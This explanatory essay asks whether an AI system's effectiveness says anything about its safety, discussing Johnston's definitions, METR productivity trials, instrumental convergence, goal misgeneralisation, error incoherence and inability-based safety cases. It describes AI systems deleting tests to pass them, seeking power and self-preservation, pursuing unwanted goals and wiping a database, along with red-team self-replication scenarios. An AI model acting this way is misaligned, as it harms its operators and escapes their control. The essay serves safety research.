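# Does an AI system's effectiveness tell us anything about its safety?

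## What do effectiveness, capability, control and safety mean for an AI system?

The effectiveness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how much more a person can do with it than without it, or how much faster they can do it. An AI system is safe if building and using it bring little expected harm, whatever the cause. A buyer can often find out fairly soon whether a system is effective by using it. Finding out whether it is safe takes longer, because the worst harms may be rare or may not have happened yet. It would therefore be useful if we could infer something about a system's safety from its effectiveness.

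In two forum posts, David Johnston asked whether an AI system's effectiveness tells us anything about its safety. "Half baked ideas: defining and measuring Artificial Intelligence system effectiveness" appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. "Change my mind: we should define and measure the effectiveness of advanced AI" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 April 2022. The posts share whole paragraphs, but "Half baked ideas" is almost certainly the earlier one. In it, Johnston wrote that an ineffective system is unlikely to raise safety concerns. He rejected this idea in "Change my mind", giving the example of a highly capable system that pursues one goal regardless of what its user wants. His general answer was that effectiveness alone supports few conclusions about safety.

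AI safety researchers look for designs that are safe and can also compete with unsafe ones, since a safe system that nobody wants will not displace a dangerous one. Johnston asked what a safe system has to compete on. He thought the usual answer, intelligence, was incomplete, because an intelligent system is useless to a buyer who can't control it. His own answer was "controllable intelligence", which he called effectiveness.

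### Effectiveness is a comparison

Johnston defined effectiveness by comparing two systems. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything they could do with Y, and can do each thing at least as fast. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster with X.

The table illustrates the definition with an invented example. It gives the hours one person would need for each of three tasks, with no AI system and with each of three systems.

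| Task | No system | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long report | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fix a fault in a program | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Translate a contract from a language the person cannot read | impossible | 3 | 3 | 2 |

System Z is strictly more effective than both X and Y because it is never slower than either and is sometimes faster. The person summarises faster with X but repairs programs faster with Y, so neither of those systems is at least as effective as the other. Mathematicians call this kind of relation a partial order because it ranks only some pairs. Calling X "more effective" than Y overall requires deciding how much each task counts, which Johnston's definition does not specify.

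This limits the definition, because Z can win on every task when there are only three, but a clean win is unlikely when the comparison covers every task that a person might undertake. Johnston noted that if each system were a specialist that helped with a single task out of a hundred, no system would be more effective than any other. A ranking is informative only to the extent that performance on some tasks predicts performance on the rest.

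The word "can" gives the definition another odd consequence. A person who has a system can choose not to use it, so on a strict reading, having a system never makes anyone less able, and the worst possible system is equal to having none. Actual users do not always know when to avoid using a tool, so their results can be worse than the definition allows.

The comparison also depends on the date, because the alternatives to a system improve over time. Johnston's example was AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs by what they showed. In 2012, when it was released, someone with AlexNet could classify a collection of images too large to sort by hand, and could do it more accurately than someone without it. Today free tools do the job much better, so AlexNet adds nothing to what a person can do. Johnston therefore proposed measures tied to a year. A system's "2022-effectiveness" is what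 it adds for a person who otherwise has only the technology and knowledge of 2022.

Which year to choose depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict whether a new system will sell should compare it with what is on the market now. A fixed year is more useful for assessing dangers, because a technology that everyone owns may still allow a great deal of harm that was impossible before, even though it gives no one an advantage over anyone else. But a fixed year is hard to apply to knowledge. If an AI system makes a scientific discovery and everyone then learns of it, we can't ask people to forget it so that we can test what they could do without the system.

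Effectiveness also depends on the user. A specialist may accomplish a lot with a system that a layperson cannot operate, while a system that explains basic chemistry helps a beginner a lot but a chemist little. Johnston noticed this problem in "Half baked ideas" and said he did not know how to deal with it. Any figure for a system's effectiveness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the user, the set of tasks and the date.

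### Capability, and how Legg and Hutter measured it

Johnston relied on two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a laboratory or a market.

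To turn the sentence into mathematics, they had to decide how the agent gets its goal. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal. Explaining the goal in words would require more language than many agents, such as dogs, have. So they did what animal trainers do and used a reward, which here is a number the environment sends to the agent to indicate how good its situation is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and whoever designs the environment decides what earns it.

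One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before each toss, the player guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The rules don't instruct the player to look for bias, but the reward makes it worthwhile.

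The full measure adds up an agent's success over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), which halves with every additional bit. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

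An agent's score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and another has 10. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one gets 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.11. An agent with a perfect score in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one gets 1/1024, or about 0.001. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played at the highest human level, has a very low universal intelligence. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations.

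Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argued that an agent that expects the world to be simple ought to do well on average, so the measure should reward it for that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents their work as a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because different weights can reverse the order of two agents that excel in different environments. Systems X and Y above raised the same difficulty, which Johnston left open and Legg and Hutter settled by choosing weights.

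No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every case. Legg and Hutter presented Υ as a definition and said that a practical test would have to approximate it.

Johnston's use of the formula also doesn't match what it measures. The formula scores an agent on the reward it receives in each environment. An agent that ignored the reward and skilfully pursued something else would usually get a low score, yet Johnston described exactly such a system as highly intelligent. He was using the word more loosely, to mean a system's ability to achieve whatever goal it is pursuing. "Capability" is a better name for this ability, which is the sense that matters for safety, since a skilful system with an unwanted goal may be dangerous whatever its score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

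### Splitting effectiveness into capability and controllability

Controllability is how reliably a system pursues the goal given to it by its operator, the person or organisation directing it. Johnston used controllability to explain the gap between capability and effectiveness.

He argues from a case in which a person states a goal and the system does all the work. If the person can convey the goal perfectly, success depends only on how good the system is at achieving goals, so effectiveness equals capability. If the person can't, the system is still just as capable, so any loss in what the person gets must come from the system pursuing something other than what the person wanted. Effectiveness is therefore capability minus whatever is lost to poor control.

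Suppose a system achieves the goal it is pursuing in 90% of attempts, and that goal is the operator's in 80% of attempts. If the two are independent, and the system never gives the operator the right result by accident, the operator succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts. The operator would have the same success rate with a system that achieved its goal in 80% of attempts and pursued the operator's goal in 90%. An operator who saw only the success rate could not tell the two systems apart.

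The split is much less clear when the person does part of the work, which is how most people use AI systems. If a translator has a system write a first draft and then corrects it, a good final text may mean that the system is capable, that it followed instructions closely, or that the translator fixed a bad draft. The translator's skill affects the result at every stage, but the multiplication above leaves it out.

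Johnston tried to fix this by treating the person and the system as a single unit and asking how well the unit could carry out somebody else's goals. He was not satisfied with the attempt. If the person cannot get the system to share their goal, the two are pursuing different things, and it is unclear what goal the unit has. Without a goal, there is nothing to measure the unit's capability against. He did not resolve the problem, and remarked that theorists had worked a great deal on intelligence but, as far as he knew, much less on controllability.

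### Safety, and where harm comes from

Safety, defined as low expected harm, depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A system that causes a small nuisance every day may be safer than one that has a slight chance of causing a catastrophe. The definition covers building a system as well as using it. Johnston thought that training a powerful model was closer to the dangerous activity than directing a finished one, because developers choose the data and the objective during training, and he considered that choice the more likely origin of a runaway process. He wrote this in 2022, when language models mostly returned text and seldom acted on their own.

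Harm can come about in three ways, and they respond differently to a change in effectiveness.

Unintended behaviour is a system's pursuit of something its operator did not ask for or want. For example, an operator tells a system to make a program pass its tests, and the system deletes the tests. Much of this behaviour is merely annoying, but a capable system may do great damage while pursuing an unwanted goal.

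In misuse, the system helps cause harm that its operator intends. For example, a thief asks for a program that steals passwords, and the system writes one that works. The thief has perfect control over the system, and that control contributes to the harm.

Failure harm occurs when a task someone depended on is done badly or not at all. For example, a hospital might rely on a system to pick out urgent cases, and the system misses a patient with a serious infection. The system has the right goal, and no one intends any harm. Johnston's posts cover unintended behaviour and dangerous operators but not failure harm, although it is the most familiar way for a machine to hurt people.

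The boundaries are sometimes unclear. If the hospital's system overlooked the patient because its developers had trained it to keep the queue short, the case looks more like unintended behaviour. The distinction depends on the goal the system was pursuing, which an outsider may have trouble finding out.

### How to measure effectiveness

Johnston considered two ways to measure effectiveness. One is to look at an organisation that uses an AI system and estimate what it would have achieved without the system. He took Google as an example and found even a rough estimate hard to make. The other is a controlled test in which people attempt a set of tasks within a time limit, with and without the system.

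METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run the second kind of test on professional programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as faults to repair and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI, with equal probability, for each of the 246 tasks. Most of the developers who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

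The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. S was plus 19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 when they were allowed to use it. After the study, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts for predictions, and they expected savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

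The trial's rules let developers leave the AI tools unused whenever they thought the tools would not help. Read strictly, Johnston's definition therefore rules out a slowdown, because developers who were allowed to use AI could still do everything they could do without it. They were still slower, apparently because they misjudged when the tools would help. A trial measures what people do with a system, which can fall short of what they could do with it. What they actually do is probably more useful for predicting near-term benefit or harm, though the gap may close as users learn.

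The result also shows why effectiveness differs from a benchmark score. A benchmark counts how many of a fixed set of problems a system solves. Usually the problems are self-contained and a program marks the answers. No person takes part, and the score isn't compared with what a person could have done alone. The models in the trial had impressive scores on programming benchmarks, but people worked more slowly when using them. These people were experts working on projects they knew very well, which left the tools little to add, and the projects' reviewers were strict about quality.

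Simpler tasks give higher figures. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types, by having programmers write a basic web server as fast as they could. Becker and colleagues put its result at a 56% speedup, but object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training text. They also caution that their own result does not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this one.

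Later models probably do speed developers up. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. For developers returning from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish a speedup.

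METR thinks that the true effect is larger. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to do that work without AI, so the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI made the most difference. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now set several AI agents to work at once. If a programmer finishes three tasks side by side in three hours, timing each task separately will show no gain, although the programmer has perhaps done three times the work. METR concluded that its method had become unreliable and began to look for others.

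The average also hides differences between tasks and between people. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The 25% is probably too high, because it is the highest of many noisy estimates, but the pattern is what we would expect from Johnston's definition.

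Researchers can also count output instead of time, but these counts can be inflated. Lines of code increase if an AI system writes long-winded code, and the number of submitted changes increases if programmers split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues mention earlier field studies that counted output in such ways and found increases of 14% to 51%, but it is hard to say how much of that was additional work. Even a count that isn't inflated may cover only one step towards what people want. Programmers also have to design software, test it and agree on it with colleagues before they can release it, and faster coding does little to speed that up. A tool could therefore be very effective for writing code and only moderately effective for releasing software. Safety researchers who run similar trials on harmful tasks, where they call the gain "uplift", also have to choose between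 measuring a step and measuring the finished result.

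## Is an AI system that nobody can put to use safe?

It is natural to think that an AI system can do little harm if nobody can get it to do anything useful. Johnston relied on this thought in "Half baked ideas", and his argument has two premises:

1. If a system is ineffective, nobody can use it to do anything they could not do already.
2. If nobody can use a system to do anything new, the system cannot cause new harm.

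The argument that an ineffective system causes no new harm works well for misuse, since a thief who can't get a system to write a password-stealing program is no more dangerous for having it. But it assumes that a system does only what somebody uses it to do.

In "Change my mind", Johnston described a system that breaks this assumption:

1. A system could be highly capable and pursue one fixed goal regardless of what anyone asked of it.
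2. It would be useless to almost everyone, because almost everyone would want it to do something else.
3. Its goal could be destructive, and a highly capable system would pursue that goal efficiently.

An ineffective system can therefore be dangerous. The hopeful argument fails because a system that no one can direct may still be able to act.

An operator who sees only a system's failures cannot tell whether it is broken or pursuing a different goal. A broken system that always adopts the operator's goal but never achieves it gives the operator a success rate of zero. So does a single-goal system that achieves its own goal in 95% of attempts but never adopts the operator's.

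The example proves that an ineffective system can be dangerous, but not how often this happens. Johnston's earlier claim was only that it is unlikely. Suppose that out of 1,000 ineffective systems, 999 don't work and one skilfully pursues a destructive goal. Learning that a system is ineffective would then be reassuring, although the risk could still be serious if that one system could do enormous damage. How much the example should worry us depends on how likely such a system is, and most objections to the example concern that likelihood.

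### Someone who shared the goal would find the system useful

Suppose the system's only goal is to make paperclips. A paperclip manufacturer might be delighted with it. Since the manufacturer can now do at least one thing faster, the system is strictly speaking neither more nor less effective than one that translates contracts but can't make paperclips. Deep Blue, a real system of this kind, could only play chess, which suited IBM because that was what it wanted to win at.

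This objection is right about the example's wording, but the danger remains. Johnston needs only a system that helps very few people with very few tasks, and he wrote that it would "not be very effective", not that it would have no effectiveness at all. If nobody shares the system's goal, the objection doesn't apply. If the goal is destructive and somebody shares it, that person has a reason to switch the system on, which increases the danger.

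On the strict reading of the definition, having a system never makes anyone less able. The example also shows that this holds only if the person can switch the system off. A paperclip system that took over its owner's steel supply and could not be stopped would leave the owner able to do less than before. It would then be less effective than no system, but the owner would find this out only once the harm had begun.

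### A system without access to the world can do little

Deep Blue was harmless partly because its only outputs were chess moves. A system on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads can't do much damage either, whatever its goal is.

This is correct, but it makes safety depend on access, and ineffectiveness is not a sign of limited access. Johnston's system is useless because it ignores instructions, and it could still ignore them if it had an internet connection and control of a factory. Companies may give a system such access hoping it will be useful, and find out only afterwards that it isn't. Even a system that can only produce text has some access to the world if people read the text or run the programs in it.

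### The goal might be harmless

Many goals, such as making paperclips, are harmless in themselves, but the usual reply is that a capable system could do great damage while pursuing one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them in systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

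The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow lists Bostrom's candidates as self-preservation, preserving one's goals, improving one's thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

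Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells it with a very powerful AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them but can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually converts the whole solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. The machine has not malfunctioned. It does all this damage to remove a tiny chance of error, because its goal gives no weight to anything else.

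Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. They defined the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

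R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do, on average, from a given state if we didn't yet know what it was rewarded for.

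A small example shows how the result arises. An agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room, where it can settle in corner A or corner B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to "off", A and B. Across these six arrangements, the reward for being off averages 2. An agent in the room picks the better corner, which gives an average reward of about 2.67, so the room has more power. Switching off is the best choice in two of the arrangements, and entering the room is best in the other four. With nine corners and ten different rewards, switching off would be best in only one arrangement in ten.

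Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose one action gives the agent all the options that another does, or a copy of them, and perhaps more. If the layout of the states meets certain conditions, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. Since an agent that is off has only one option, most reward functions favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to agents that don't choose perfectly, provided changing the agent's target changes the outcomes it picks.

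*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges limits to its theorem. One is that gaining power can be a detour from an agent's goal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the action that leads to more power is not the more likely to be best. The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

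#### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, much stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

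Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep forever but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents really did tend to enter it, we could easily make them harmless. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same and care little about how many there were. But then the number of states available after an action is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about switching off is much weaker.

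Thorstad's deeper objection is that reshuffling rewards does not resemble how agents get their goals. A person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values that person assigns to these outcomes would favour a crime, but this doesn't make a decently raised person likely to commit one. Training, like upbringing, can make some goals far more likely than others, and the theorem does not model training.

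Gallow reaches a related conclusion even when he grants that goals are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she would be more likely to choose some acts than others. He finds that she would favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, although having more choices later may sometimes require staying alive or gaining resources.

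Even these modest results are open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the thesis against Gallow, concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's size as well as its direction.

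These criticisms don't apply equally to Johnston's example. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he has other values that count against it. A single-goal system has no other values by definition, so it lacks this reason for restraint. The criticism that training makes some goals more likely than others still applies, because it concerns which goals systems end up with.

Gallow also gives an example in which Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning herself would only delay the milk. The paperclip machine differs because it has no deadline and can always gain a little more certainty. Whether a harmless goal is safe to pursue therefore seems to depend on details such as whether the system can ever finish and whether delay makes the result worse.

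Johnston's conclusion doesn't depend on how this debate is settled. He needs only one possible goal to be destructive, and some goals are destructive on any view. Instrumental convergence affects how many other goals we should count as destructive, and therefore how likely a single-goal system is to be dangerous.

### Nobody would build such a system

A company that trained a system to answer questions and got one that only made paperclips would presumably delete it and start again. Arguments about AI catastrophe usually take this into account. Joseph Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, is about systems with unwanted goals that are still "superficially attractive to deploy", which a system that ignored every request would not be.

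The objection shows that an obviously useless system is unlikely to last long, but it doesn't rule out harm before the developers delete the system, for example during training or testing. It also depends on the developers noticing the problem in time. Developers normally choose the training data and rewards instead of writing the goal into the system directly, so a system may learn a different goal that happens to earn the same rewards.

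Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a neural network to play by giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned just as many points during training as going for the coin.

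Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They think this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent system can cause only accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The network picked up some coins, but this is weak evidence that it was pursuing them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so survived to run past more places where a coin might be.

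Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in other games. They trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Another network learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third network earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned no points.

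Like Johnston's system, these networks competently pursue something their developers didn't want. They also show why developers might keep such a system. In training, the CoinRun network did exactly what its developers hoped for, so it looked effective. It became useless for collecting coins only when the levels changed, and by then a real system might already be in use.

The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. But developers have to think of the right thing to vary, which is simple with a coin in a two-dimensional game and probably much harder with a system that works in thousands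 of different settings.

### Do language models resemble the example?

The CoinRun network was small and was trained only on its game. Thorstad doubts that language models, which train on text about nearly everything, would make similar mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

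This is good evidence that the model understood what people would want. It is weaker evidence about the goal a system would pursue, because describing good conduct is easier than acting well over a long task. A single-goal system could also understand its instructions perfectly and still not follow them.

AI Frontiers gives a more general reason to think that language models are different. They learned mostly by imitating human text, and the goals they show in conversation are roughly human. They have also become much better at reasoning without becoming maximisers of anything, whereas Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect better reasoners to pursue a goal more single-mindedly.

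Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related question by measurement: when a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should produce consistent errors. A system that is merely confused should produce erratic ones. They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

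Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is erratic.

Suppose a model writes a program many times, and each version either passes or fails one test. If every version fails, the error is 1 and all of it comes from bias, so the incoherence is 0. If 80% of the versions pass, the error is 0.2, of which 0.04 comes from bias and 0.16 from variance. The incoherence is then 0.16/0.2, or 0.8.

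Hägele and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task in most experiments. They scored each attempted software repair by which of the task's tests it passed.

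The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. When the researchers divided the attempts at each task into a shorter and a longer half, the two halves did about equally well overall, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more erratic. The pattern is therefore not only due to hard tasks taking longer. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every attempt, although the researchers chose this question because its answers varied unusually widely.

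Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but size had a mixed effect on how consistent those errors were. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions they tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

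The more erratic errors that larger models make on hard questions may partly reflect improvement. For a single test that a program either passes or fails, incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that goes from always failing to passing half the time halves its error, but its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. Improvement can't easily explain the difference between short and long attempts, because their scores were about the same.

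Consistent errors also don't prove that a model has an unwanted goal. It may give the same wrong answer 30 times because it has a fact wrong. The experiments suggest that, on long tasks with known answers, these models' failures look less like those of a single-goal system than we might have feared. Hägele and colleagues expect future systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a bad goal. One of their examples of failures that seem to serve no goal is a coding tool that, according to a news report, wiped a company's database. Such a system may be of little use and still do damage, so a useless system isn't necessarily safe, even if it has no fixed goal.

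Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well, so the tasks leave out the case that matters most for Johnston's example, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In that case, as in a CoinRun level where running right earns the same reward as finding the coin, a more capable model may learn the wrong thing more reliably. The researchers worry that errors of this kind would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

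AI Frontiers raises a similar concern about reasoning models. These models first learn to imitate human text, then receive further training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, as in mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes found incomprehensible. The further training could pull models away from the human-like goals they picked up through imitation.

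Human-like goals would not make a system safe either. People have them and are still dangerous to one another, partly because they compete for scarce resources and prepare for the worst from their rivals. AI Frontiers suggests that humans and capable AI systems could compete in the same way, and proposes giving such systems the right to make contracts and hold property so that both sides gain more from cooperating. Unlike the paperclip machine, a system with human-like goals could be useful to many people, but it could still be dangerous.

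## What kind of weakness does make an AI system safe?

The single-goal system is useless because it ignores its user, but it may still be able to do a great deal. Weakness makes a system safe when the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tried. Safety researchers call this reasoning an inability argument.

### The steps of an inability argument

An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965.

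*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for AI might look like. It compares an AI system to a robber and considers why he won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant (inability), he might be in jail (control), or he might not be the sort of person who steals (trustworthiness). The head of the security firm might also vouch that the diamond is secure, which corresponds to relying on a trusted AI adviser. Only the argument from inability doesn't depend on controls, the system's trustworthiness or an adviser.

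To show that an AI system is like the infant, developers have to establish six things:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, has listed ways in which users or the system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed harmless "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of people doing them.
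4. Fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will still fail after whatever it learns, or whatever people do to modify it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers, or the system itself, would be.

One plan on such a list might be for a system to earn money online and copy itself from server to server until it had considerable resources. Clymer and colleagues suggest a modest proxy task: opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. A system that can't open an account is unlikely to be able to carry out the whole plan.

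No red team will think of every plan or build the best possible tools, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of each task. If a system can't find a flaw in a short program even with hints, it is far from being able to break into a bank's computers, and a clever new prompt probably won't change that. But if a system can do everything except the last step, an attacker might supply that step.

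Clymer and colleagues thought that these tests could provide strong evidence, but they rated the argument "weak" in scalability, meaning that it would not work for very capable systems. They reasoned that a system that could do half of the intellectual work in a major economy could probably also support itself and spread on the internet. A system that is effective at enough different things is therefore unlikely to have the kind of weakness that would make it safe, though being effective at nothing doesn't guarantee that weakness either.

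*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest routes to harm, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one such route, the system helps someone with technical training but no security experience reach the level of an apprentice hacker. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system. Nobody can write exercises for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so for those the template relies on monitoring how people use the system after release and revising the safety case if something new turns up.

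Evaluators must also test the system without its safeguards. A model that refuses to write a virus gets the same score as one that doesn't know how, but a user may be able to persuade the first model to write it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore treats an inability argument as a claim about the model before its developers add safeguards.

### A poor result is not an upper limit

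An inability argument needs an upper limit on what anyone could get out of a system. Low effectiveness shows only that particular people, with a particular set-up, got little out of it. Let P(s) be how well the system performs a dangerous task with set-up s, which covers the user's skill, the prompts, the tools and any further training. Then

$$\max_{s \,\in\, \text{tested}} P(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \,\in\, \text{realistic}} P(s)$$

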